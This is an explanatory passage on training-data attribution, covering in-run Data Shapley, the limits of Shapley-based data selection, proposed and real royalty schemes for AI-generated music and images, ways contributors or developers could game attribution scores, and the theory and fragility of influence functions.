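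Calculating a separate gradient for every example would slow training severely, so Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid doing it. In a simple linear layer, an example's gradient is a grid in which each of the layer's inputs, a, is multiplied by each entry of the gradient at its outputs, b. The dot product of two examples' gradients equals (a₁ · a₂)(b₁ · b₂), so the program never has to build the grids. Ordinary training of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, processed 76.2 examples per second. Computing first-order shares reduced this to 70.5, and computing second-order shares reduced it to 34.4. Without the shortcut, the speeds were 4.2 and 1.8, respectively.

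The change of question affects how credit is divided. Suppose a run processes document A early and its paraphrase B much later. A lowers the loss on "Lund" considerably, but the model already predicts "Lund" well by the time it reaches B, so B's gradient lowers the loss only a little further. A therefore gets most of the credit, although Data Shapley gives the two equal shares. This does not break the symmetry axiom, because A and B played different roles in that run. The unequal split is a fair account of where this particular model learned the fact, but it would be an odd basis for calling A the better document.

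In-run shares also don't predict what would happen if the model were trained without an example, because each one-update game starts from the parameters that the full dataset produced. Without that example, later updates would have started from different parameters, and the model might have learned the same thing from other examples.

The shares can show when an example contributed. For a query of mathematical text, general web pages had positive shares in the first few updates. Their shares then became negative and later settled near zero, while scientific papers contributed far out of proportion to their number. Wang, Mittal and colleagues think general text teaches basic grammar and common knowledge early on and matters less once the model has learned these.

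The method requires developers to choose the query before training starts, or to save versions of the model during training and approximate the shares afterwards. Its efficient calculation also works only for plain gradient descent, whereas most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates. The 2024 preprint of *Data Shapley in One Training Run* treated plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) argues that the original method does not carry over directly to Adam, and proposes a version for it.

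### Contribution without shared words

Wang, Mittal and colleagues used their method to compare contribution with resemblance. They took a passage from the training data, such as part of a Wikipedia article about a band that recruited new musicians, and had GPT-4 write several versions that were less and less like it. The least similar version shared only a broad topic with the original, which for the band passage meant a short story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. They then used each version as a query and recorded where the original passage ranked among about 320,000 training passages.

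| Query | In-run share, first order | In-run share, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the original, word for word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

BM25 was the best at finding the original of the heavy paraphrase, because enough distinctive words survived. For the text on a similar topic, the original fell to about 20,900th place by word overlap but stayed in the top 0.05% by in-run share. The article about the band supports nothing in the story about the violinist, so it wouldn't help a reader check the story. But by the in-run measure, training on the article did more to make the story predictable than training on nearly all the other passages.

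Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that the owners of some training data should receive royalties even when a model's output does not resemble their work. The experiment gives only limited support for this. A rank of 142 shows that 141 passages contributed more, but not how large any share was. If thousands of passages about musicians contributed almost equally, each would have a tiny share. GPT-4 also wrote the queries, so the shares measure how much the training data lowered GPT-2's loss on GPT-4's text, not how it led GPT-2 to generate a story.

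### Choosing data by Shapley value

Many researchers select training data by ranking examples by their Data Shapley values and keeping the top k. This assumes that examples with high values will perform well together. The results have been inconsistent, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*.

They give an example with three contributors and a test that covers three subjects equally. In one case, each contributor has data on a different subject, and any two together score 2/3. In the other, contributors 1 and 2 have data on the same two subjects, and contributor 3 has data on the third. Contributors 1 and 2 together still score 2/3, but either of them with contributor 3 scores 1. In both cases, all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, so nobody could tell from the values whether the choice of pair matters.

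A small change makes selection worse than chance. Suppose the third subject counts for 20% of the test and the other two count for 40% each. Contributors 1 and 2 then have shares of 0.4 each, and contributor 3 has 0.2. Keeping the two contributors with the largest shares gives a score of 0.8. The other two pairs each score 1, so a randomly chosen pair would score 0.93 on average.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only Shapley values to decide whether one set of examples is at least as good as another. They measure how often the rule is right when the first set is at least as good, and how often it is right when the first set is worse, each under the least favourable performance measure. These two rates add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. A performance measure for n examples has 2ⁿ − 1 separate values, and the Shapley formula reduces them to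 n numbers. For any two sets, one performance measure can favour the first while another with the same Shapley values favours the second. The same argument applies to leave-one-out effects and Banzhaf values.

This is a worst case over all possible performance measures, and real ones are less extreme. Wang, Yang and colleagues identify two conditions under which selection by Shapley value is optimal. The first is that the data is a mixture of good and bad examples, and swapping a bad example for a good one never lowers performance. If there are k good examples, the k examples with the highest Shapley values are then the best choice.

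The second is a performance measure of the form

v(S) = f(w₀ + sum of wᵢ over the examples in S)

where f never decreases. Each example then has a fixed weight, and more total weight never hurts. The Ida Brandt example fits this description, although no linear forecast could reproduce it. Give D a weight of 2, A and B a weight of 1 each and C a weight of 0, and let the model answer correctly when the total is at least 3. The two documents with the highest shares, D and either A or B, are indeed enough. The example with three contributors does not fit. Contributor 2 is worth more than contributor 3 alone, but less once contributor 1 has joined, so no fixed weights can work.

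Experiments support this account. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained logistic regression models on several datasets, flipped the labels of some examples, and compared the top k examples by Shapley value with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. On the original datasets, Shapley selection was sometimes slightly better than the average random subset and sometimes worse, and always well below the best one. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best random subset. Selection also tended to work better when a function of the form above closely fitted the measured performance. Practitioners can therefore use the fit as a rough test of whether Shapley selection will work, using data from the models they train to estimate the Shapley values.

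This helps explain the earlier successes. In the chest X-ray dataset, 20% of a random sample had wrong labels, and the skin lesion pictures came from an image search. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found negative in-run shares for about 16% of a sample of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. After they removed the text with negative shares, GPT-2 reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer updates. Some of the removed text was noise, but some may only have differed from the text used to measure performance. In all these cases, the values mainly served to remove bad data, which is easier than choosing the best combination of good data.

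*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) replaces top-k selection with a method that splits the performance measure into simpler parts for which Shapley values are informative, then combines the results non-linearly. This could help in the example of the three contributors, because shares calculated separately for each subject would show that contributors 1 and 2 cover the same material and that only contributor 3 covers the rest.

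### Is failure at selection a failure of the Shapley value?

A defender of Data Shapley can reply that it is meant to divide credit fairly, not to find the best subset. AIhub's *What is my data worth* (2020) presents data valuation as splitting a profit that several sources have already earned together. The axioms take account of what smaller groups would earn, but none of them guarantees that the examples with the highest shares will form the best group. Symmetry even conflicts with good selection. Contributors 1 and 2 supplied the same data, so a fair scheme must give them equal shares, but someone choosing two contributors should take only one of them.

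This reply succeeds as a defence of the shares, but it also undermines Ghorbani and Zou's main evidence for Data Shapley, which was that removing examples with high values hurts a model and removing those with low values helps it. Success at removal cannot support the shares as a fair division if failure at selection does not count against them. The shares must then be justified by arguments for the axioms and the chosen measure of performance, along with evidence that the estimates are accurate. Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly what their data's Shapley value implies, and they noted that the values leave out considerations such as privacy.

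## Paying creators for AI-generated work

Companies that sell AI-generated songs and pictures earn money from models trained on other people's work. Researchers and music organisations have proposed ways to share that money with the creators. A scheme could pay a songwriter because an output resembles her song, because her song changed the model, or because the parties agreed on a fixed share. These rules can give the same person very different amounts.

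### The Shapley royalty share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose dividing the revenue from each output by Shapley value. The players are copyright owners, each with a whole collection of work. For an output x, the value of a group S of owners is

v(S) = log [p_S(x) / p₀(x)]

Here p_S(x) is the probability that a model trained on the group's work would produce x from the user's prompt, and p₀(x) is the same probability for a model trained only on public-domain material. With base-2 logarithms, the value is in bits, and each bit represents a doubling of the output's probability. An owner's royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all the owners' Shapley values, with any negative values first set to zero.

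Suppose a music service's model generates a short tune, and Anna and Ben each own a catalogue of music. The tune has a probability of 1/64 if the model is trained without either catalogue, 1/8 with Anna's, 1/16 with Ben's and 1/4 with both. Counting each doubling from 1/64 as one bit, these four cases have values of 0, 3, 2 and 4 bits. Anna adds 3 bits if she joins first and 2 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is the average, 2.5. Ben adds 2 or 1, so his is 1.5. If the service divides €100 between them in proportion to these values, Anna gets €62.50 and Ben gets €37.50.

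Wang, Deng and colleagues tested the formula by fine-tuning models on different combinations of owners' data. In one experiment, the owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The artist whose style an image imitated received the largest share, and when a prompt asked for a blend of styles, the formula credited the artists in the blend. In another experiment, each owner held one part of a large text collection. For a medical abstract, the largest Shapley value went to a collection of medical abstracts and the next largest to full medical papers. Wikipedia had a small positive value, while the proceedings of the European Parliament, much of which is not in English, had a negative one.

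Nobody knows the correct share for a painting, so the researchers checked whether the shares matched what a viewer would expect from the style or subject. The formula passes in these easy cases, where the works that resemble the output are also the ones that influenced it. The experiments do not show whether the formula is right when resemblance and influence differ. The image experiments also started from Stable Diffusion, a model trained on billions of web images that almost certainly included paintings by all four artists, so the baseline was not really free of their work. This could make their shares too small or distort the split.

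The results for outputs unrelated to any owner's work are harder to defend. When the researchers asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos from models whose paid owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, the four shares were nearly equal. Wang, Deng and colleagues regard this as a success because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. But dividing each contribution by the total hides how large the total is. Four owners who each contribute 0.01 bits get the same shares as four who each contribute 10 bits, so a service would pay Starbucks about a quarter of the owners' money for a Coca-Cola logo.

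The formula does not determine how much of the money goes to the owners as a group. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest adding the AI developer as another player and giving any group without the developer a value of zero. In the example, the developer would get 54% of the total, Anna 29% and Ben 17%. If the owners' contributions simply added up, the developer would get exactly half, and overlap between catalogues raises its share. In the experiments, too, the developer's share was much larger than any owner's. The developer gets this much because it can block the whole project, and the calculation ignores what the computing or the songs cost to produce.

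Calculating exact shares requires a model for every subset of owners, so Wang, Deng and colleagues think the scheme would work best with a handful of large owners. A service with millions of sales a day could calculate shares for a random sample of outputs and apply the averages to its total revenue. This gives the right totals on average if the price of an output is unrelated to how its revenue should be split.

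### Royalties from estimated influence

For music services, which have many contributors, *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme that needs less computation. It is called Generative Content ID, after the YouTube system that finds copyrighted music in videos and sends the revenue to the music's owners. The scheme would estimate each training song's leave-one-out effect on the log-probability of a generated piece, then multiply that estimate by a measure of the piece's use, such as its number of streams.

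The models in the experiments generate music as a sequence of events, such as notes and durations. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its events, so a training song's influence on the passage is also the sum of its influences on those events. A platform could therefore calculate royalties for a short clip as easily as for a whole piece.

Deng, Jiang and colleagues estimated the effects with two gradient methods, TRAK and LoGra. To test them, they removed random groups of training pieces, retrained the model, and compared the actual effects with the sums of the estimates. For a model fine-tuned on 28,000 transcriptions of pop songs, the rank correlation was 0.41 for LoGra and 0.37 for TRAK. It was between 0.01 and 0.07 for three automatic measures of musical similarity.

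This is good evidence against paying by resemblance if the aim is to reward influence, but weaker evidence for paying by LoGra. A correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation in the rankings unexplained. Some of that is random variation between training runs, but it can still make a songwriter's payment wrong.

Resemblance gave some indication of influence, since the few training pieces with the highest average influence were noticeably more similar to the generated music than the rest were. Listeners' ratings in a separate test showed much the same pattern as the automatic measures. Similarity rose again among the pieces ranked lowest for influence, so some pieces that sound like an output may have made that output less likely.

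Deng, Jiang and colleagues also looked for "hidden influencers", training pieces that have high influence scores but do not sound like the output. Removing these pieces and retraining the model made it worse at predicting a generated piece. A scheme that paid only for resemblance would pay the creators of these pieces nothing.

Even with perfect scores, a platform would have to choose a payment rule. The researchers simulated royalties for 500 generated pieces, paying only the K most influential training pieces for each one. The money could be split equally, in proportion to the scores, or by rank, with the second piece getting half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The table gives the percentage of royalties that went to the top-earning 1% of the 28,000 training pieces.

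| Payment rule | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59.6% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Proportional to score | 59.6% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| By rank | 59.6% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% |

The influence scores are the same in every cell, so the differences come entirely from the payment rule and the choice of K.

### What the music licences measure

In September 2025, the Swedish music rights society STIM announced a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' music. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers generate songs. Desmarais (2025) reported that Songfox would use technology from another company, Sureel, to trace its outputs to human works so that the artists could earn revenue.

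STIM divides payments for training equally among all the works in the licence, so these payments require no attribution. Payments for generated music are supposed to depend on each work's influence on the output. STIM's *License for AI services* requires the AI company to use an approved attribution supplier and to report which works influenced the output and to what extent. If the attribution results are not reliable enough, STIM will divide the payments for generated music according to how the service used the works in its training data.

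According to the launch announcement, *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of rights societies, Sureel's technology can trace every output to the works that influenced it and make revenues auditable in real time. But STIM's guidance for its members calls attribution "relatively new and untested". STIM initially requires monthly analyses from licensees so that it can evaluate the technology, and it deliberately limited the licence's repertoire at launch.

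Sureel claims to measure influence and describes its technology as the first to go beyond "simple resemblance" (*WMG’s Sureel teams up with Symphonic*, Music Business Worldwide, July 2026). The technology splits each work into elements, which the company calls the work's "AI DNA", and traces how models use them. The article gives no formula and no comparison with retraining, so a songwriter could not tell from it whether a score of 2% is an estimate of a leave-one-out effect, a share of a total, or a refined measure of similarity.

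STIM's licence also requires the attribution supplier to be a neutral third party. In June 2026, Warner Music Group (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Sureel. Warner said Sureel would continue as a standalone platform serving the whole industry, but Warner owns a large catalogue that could compete with other owners' music for the same royalties. Outside checks of the scores therefore matter more than they did when STIM chose Sureel. Two organisations of independent music publishers, IMPEL and IMPF, have started such a check. Music Week's *IMPEL and IMPF collaborate on sandbox project with Sureel AI* reports that their members will test Sureel on selected works in a closed environment to learn how it detects and measures the use of their music.

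SOCAN, the Canadian rights society, approved a different supplier, Musical AI, in July 2026. Musical AI examines a generated track and estimates what proportion of it traces back to particular recordings and compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Canada’s SOCAN names Musical AI as its attribution partner*. The company likens its reports to the split sheets on which co-writers record their shares of a song. Unlike co-writers, who negotiate and sign a split sheet, a songwriter whose work is in an AI model's training data has to trust the supplier's estimate.

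Even less is public about how other deals divide money. Symphonic, a distributor for independent musicians, lets its artists opt in to Sureel's licensed datasets, but Music Business Worldwide found no details of the revenue terms or which AI developers were taking part. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (November 2026) reported that Symphonic had also made a licensing deal with the AI company Sonilo. The deal promises artists compensation for training, though questions remain about royalties.

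| Scheme | Money for training | Money for outputs | Public evidence of what the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIM and Sureel | Equal share for each work | By attribution, if reliable | Claimed influence, no formula |
| Symphonic and Sureel | Terms undisclosed | Terms undisclosed | Claimed influence, no formula |
| SOCAN and Musical AI | Terms not announced | Terms not announced | Estimated proportion of a track, no formula |
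| Symphonic and Sonilo | Promised, basis unclear | Unclear | None |

More schemes are likely. In May 2026, members of STIM and the Finnish society Teosto approved a separate category of rights for AI, though Teosto said the first licensing models were still being set up.

### When the dispute is about copying

A court deciding whether an AI company has infringed copyright doesn't usually need to divide any value among creators. *GEMA v OpenAI*, brought by the German rights society GEMA, came before a Munich court in November 2025. The issue was whether OpenAI had reproduced song lyrics. Comparing texts, as OLMoTrace does, can help answer that question. A match of several verses is strong evidence of copying, but it doesn't show what fraction of OpenAI's revenue the songwriter should receive.

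In the United States, an infringement claim typically requires both access to the original and substantial similarity to it, as Deng, Jiang and colleagues explain. They interpret access as influence on the output and suggest that their method could help establish it. But their hidden influencers affect an output without being substantially similar to it, so the creators of those pieces would probably have no infringement claim based on the output. They would still have a case for payment under a contract that rewards influence.

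### Splitting and copying a catalogue

Once scores determine payments, contributors have a reason to change how they submit their work. Wang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that owners could merge, split or copy their data to increase their royalty shares, or pad it with public-domain or AI-generated images.

Suppose Anna opens a second account and uploads a near-copy of her whole catalogue, and the copy leaves the model unchanged. Ben now adds 2 bits only if he comes before both of Anna's accounts, which happens in a third of the orders, and otherwise adds 1 bit. His Shapley value falls from 1.5 to 4/3, and Anna's two accounts share the remaining 8/3. Splitting the catalogue can have the opposite effect. If Anna puts half her songs in each account, and neither half affects the tune without the other, Ben adds 2 bits unless both accounts come before him.

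| Anna's accounts | Anna's total from €100 | Ben's payment |
|---|---|---|
| One account | €62.50 | €37.50 |
| Two near-copies | €66.67 | €33.33 |
| Ten near-copies | €72.73 | €27.27 |
| Two halves that work only together | €58.33 | €41.67 |

Registering copies would also increase a creator's share under the simpler rule that STIM uses for training money, unless someone removed the copies first. If Anna has 60 of the 100 works in a licence, she gets 60% of the money. If she registers a near-copy of each, she has 120 of 160 works and gets 75%.

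Under a rule based on exact leave-one-out effects, Anna would lose money by using the same trick. Before copying, her effect is 2 bits and Ben's is 1. Afterwards, both of her accounts have an effect of zero, like documents A and B in the Ida Brandt example, and Ben gets all €100. That removes the incentive to copy one's own work, but a rival could reduce Anna's royalties to nothing by uploading a near-copy of her catalogue. Under the Shapley rule, Anna, Ben and the rival would each get a third, so Anna would lose less but the rival would profit.

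Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest exploring semivalues, a family of rules that includes the Banzhaf value and does not require the shares to add up to the total. They also point out that earlier work on resisting copies concerned the values themselves, whereas royalties depend on the ratios between them. With two near-copies, Anna's total Banzhaf value stays at 2.5 bits, but Ben's falls to 1.25, so her share of the money rises to 66.67%, just as it does under the Shapley rule. With ten copies, her share would drop below 5%, so the Banzhaf rule discourages crude copying but still rewards a single careful copy.

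Grouping apparent copies, as Burnat and Davidson propose, would help in this case. But a royalty scheme would need to group songs carefully, because covers and songs in the same style can be near-copies that different people made legitimately.

### Scores that a participant can inflate

Copies are visible to someone who can inspect the data, but in federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without showing one another their data. Each sends only updates to the model, and the organisers may use attribution scores to decide how to reward them. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that one participant could substantially inflate its score without reducing the model's accuracy, across several datasets, models and scoring methods. The manipulation also changed how the honest participants ranked against one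 another, and in the researchers' illustrated example, most of them lost some of their share.

An organiser who monitors only accuracy would therefore not notice this. Gao and colleagues studied participants who send updates during training. A songwriter who uploads recordings cannot do that, so the findings do not apply directly to music licences. They are more relevant to hospitals that train a diagnostic model together and divide the money by contribution.

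### Checking the company that pays

The company that calculates the scores may also have a reason to falsify them. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* considers a developer that pays contributors in proportion to their predictive attribution scores. The developer could halve its payments by halving every score. A contributor who retrained a few models to measure the forecast error could not be sure of catching this, because they would not know the error of the best possible linear forecast.

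The paper's solution is a protocol between a prover, here the developer, and a verifier with much less computing power. The verifier sends a request, and the prover answers with its scores and some of the retraining results that the verifier needs. The verifier spot-checks these by retraining models itself. It then rejects the scores or accepts them as close to the best possible linear forecast.

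If both sides follow the protocol, the verifier gets scores whose mean squared error is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover cheats, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier either rejects the scores or still gets nearly optimal ones, except with probability δ. The verifier must retrain a number of models proportional to 1/ε², regardless of how many training examples there are. A simpler version, in which the prover only sends its scores, requires a number proportional to 1/ε³. For a tolerance of 0.1, the number of retrained models is a constant times 100 in the first version and a constant times 1,000 in the simpler one.

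That takes far less computation than calculating the scores from scratch, but a hundred training runs of a large commercial model would still be far beyond a songwriter or a rights society. The tolerance is also a problem when many people each have a small effect. Suppose that 10,000 songs each raise a model's output by 0.0001 when they are in the training set and lower it by 0.0001 when they are not, so the output runs from −1 to 1. If the developer halves every score, the mean squared error over random half-sized training sets rises by only about 0.000025. To be sure of catching this, the verifier would need a tolerance ε below 0.000025, which would make 1/ε² more than 1.6 billion. The number of songs can therefore affect the number of training runs indirectly, through the tolerance needed to protect the songs' owners.

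The protocol also checks only whether the scores are good forecasts. If Anna uploads her catalogue twice, an honest developer can compute accurate scores for both accounts, and the verifier will rightly accept them. Whether Anna should be paid for both has to be settled in the contract.

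## Influence functions: which change in training they describe

The proposal to pay musicians by estimated influence and much of the fact-tracing work relied on gradient methods. TRAK, LoGra and EK-FAC build on the influence function, which estimates the effect of a small change in a training example's weight. Researchers long interpreted the result as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect. That interpretation is correct for simple models, but in deep networks the result is often only weakly related to the leave-one-out effect.

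Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual observations can distort an estimate. *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) traces them to Hampel in 1974 and Cook in 1979. They were rare in machine learning until *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute them efficiently enough for neural networks.

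### From an example's weight to a query's loss

Let J(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Koh and Liang give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ). The formula describes how the best parameters, θ(ε), move as ε changes from zero:

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
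2. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The result is H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how steeply J curves in each direction.
3. Solve for the movement of the parameters: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Take the dot product with the query's gradient to get the effect on the query's loss: dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q) · H⁻¹∇L(z).
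5. Removing the example takes away its weight of 1/n, so set ε to −1/n:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Suppose a model has one parameter, its guess at a number, and trains on 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss (θ − z)²/2, the best guess is the mean, 4, and H is 1. The example 10 has a gradient of 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula estimates that removing it would change the guess by −6/4, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining without it would give 2, the mean of the other three numbers. The estimate is off because the formula extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in weight, while removing 10 takes away a quarter of the total weight. With 1,000 numbers, the estimated change would be off by only about 0.1%.

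Unlike the plain dot product of gradients behind TracIn, this formula includes the inverse Hessian. Suppose a model has two parameters, and J has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The query's gradient is (2, 1). One document has gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), so their dot products with the query's gradient are 2 and 1. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the first by 10 and the second by 0.1, giving 0.2 and 10. The order reverses because changing the first parameter raises the loss on the rest of the training data far more than an equal change in the second.

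Koh and Liang found that this correction matters for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to harm it. In fact, many of the harmful images were also 7s. To the model, they were so different from the test image that training on them made it less confident that the test image was a 7.

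A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it. They approximate the product H⁻¹∇L(q) directly, once for each query q, and then take its dot product with each training gradient. One of their methods, LiSSA, estimates the product from randomly chosen training examples. Ten repeats of 5,000 draws gave accurate estimates for a set of 55,000 images.

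### Assumptions that deep networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum, that the loss has second derivatives, and that J is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions. Koh and Liang tested such a model on a misclassified digit by removing the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and retraining after each removal. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss. They also reported a good match for a small neural network.

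Most neural networks meet none of the conditions fully. Suppose a model's output is θ₁ + θ₂. If 4 is the best output, (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2) are equally good, and J is flat along the line that joins them. Flat directions have zero curvature, so the inverse Hessian does not exist. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that large networks typically stop training at parameters that are not a minimum, where the curvature can be negative. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

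In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how well the formula works under these conditions. Their first network, trained on measurements of iris flowers, was small enough for them to compute its Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Approximating the inverse Hessian made only a marginal difference here.

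For larger image classifiers, they chose the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images estimated to influence it most, then retrained the network without each of those 40 in turn. The table gives the rank correlations, with the networks listed roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
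| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | | |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The results were usually worse for deeper networks, and on CIFAR-10 weight decay sometimes made them worse too. They also varied with the query. On the small network with weight decay, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

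On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, all correlations were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining was reliable at this scale. When they continued training on all the data for two more passes, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one training image. They suggested measuring the effects of groups of examples instead.

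### Five differences from retraining

Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates in deep networks are often erroneous. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that much of the mismatch is not error at all. They divided the difference between leave-one-out retraining and the computed estimate into five parts:

- Warm-start gap: retraining starts again from the original random parameters, while the formula describes what happens near the trained ones.
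- Proximity gap: damping has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the trained parameters.
- Non-convergence gap: if training stopped early, further training changes the model even when no example is missing.
- Linearisation error: the formula extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in weight.
- Solver error: methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse Hessian.

The warm-start gap can exist even when a model fits its data perfectly. Suppose a model has two parameters and two training examples, one requiring θ₁ + θ₂ = 4 and the other θ₁ − θ₂ = 2. Gradient descent from (0, 0) leads to (3, 1). If we remove the second example and continue from (3, 1), nothing changes, because the model already fits the first. If we instead retrain from (0, 0), gradient descent leads to (2, 2). The influence formula gives an effect of zero, because the second example's gradient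 is zero when the model fits it exactly. This agrees with continued training but not with retraining from scratch.

To see the non-convergence gap, suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped when the guess was 3. Continuing without the 10 would take the guess to 2, a change of −1. But continuing with all four numbers would take it to 4, so removing the 10 makes a difference of −2. Bae and colleagues consider the effect of the extra training a nuisance because it doesn't measure the example's influence.

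### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that is left once the first three gaps become part of the question. They called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ stands for the trained parameters, whether or not they are a minimum, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

with ε set to 1/n for a removal. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions f on the training inputs xᵢ. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third penalises movement of the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes a trained model that shifts to fit one example less well while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

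D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new prediction y lies above a straight-line forecast made from the old prediction yˢ:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ) · (y − yˢ)

For the loss (y − t)²/2, this simplifies to (y − yˢ)²/2. The correct answer t drops out, so the first term keeps the model close to its earlier predictions and doesn't train it further. In the example where training stopped at 3, the PBRF for removing the 10 (without damping) is a guess of 0.67. That is a change of −2.33, which is closer to the removal's own effect of −2 than the −1 from continued training is.

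At ε = 0, the trained parameters minimise this new objective by construction, so the inverse-Hessian derivation works again, with G + λI replacing the original Hessian. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature from the network's own nonlinearity and has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. Practitioners were already using G + λI as a convenient substitute for the Hessian. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for language models too.

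For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three alternatives. These are the rank correlations for changes in test loss on a tenth of MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
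| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each figure is imprecise because there are so few examples, but the contrast between the first and last columns is clear. The pattern also held in tests beyond MNIST, including regression, image reconstruction and a small language model. The three gaps contributed more than the two errors, which were at least ten times smaller for most networks. For the language model, which trained for only ten passes to avoid overfitting, the non-convergence gap was the largest. For logistic regression, all five parts were small.

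Training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and widening the network reduced the linearisation error. More damping reduced both errors but increased the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error, so a formula that approximates the PBRF well for one example may not do so for a large group.

Computing the PBRF takes a separate optimisation, and influence-function estimates can miss it, as LeNet's 0.52 shows. The formula was therefore not bound to match the target that Bae and colleagues chose, which makes the PBRF a useful target for engineers who want to improve the approximation. Bae and colleagues also argue that it suits many uses of influence functions, such as finding wrong labels, because these do not need exact leave-one-out effects.

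The PBRF does not help someone who wants to know what a model would have done without a document, because that is a question about retraining. The correlations with retraining from scratch were all close to zero. Those figures may be somewhat too low, since the retrained models trained 50% longer than the original, so the measured changes partly reflect the extra training.

Even after this explanation, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the reason for the fragility unclear, so they went back to the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. By 2026, the PBRF had become a standard part of the subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, presents it as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

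### Behaviour, intervention and training process

Bae and colleagues had shown that one formula estimates a different quantity from the one researchers had assumed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, extended this idea to attribution methods in general. They argue that a question about influence has no definite answer until researchers specify three things: the behaviour to measure, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. The influence is then the expected difference in that behaviour between the new model and the original.

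| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output on the query | Add an artificial loss | One step |
| Gradient dot product | Loss on the query | Add weight to the example | One step |
| TracIn | Loss on the query | Add weight to the example | Sum over saved versions of the model |
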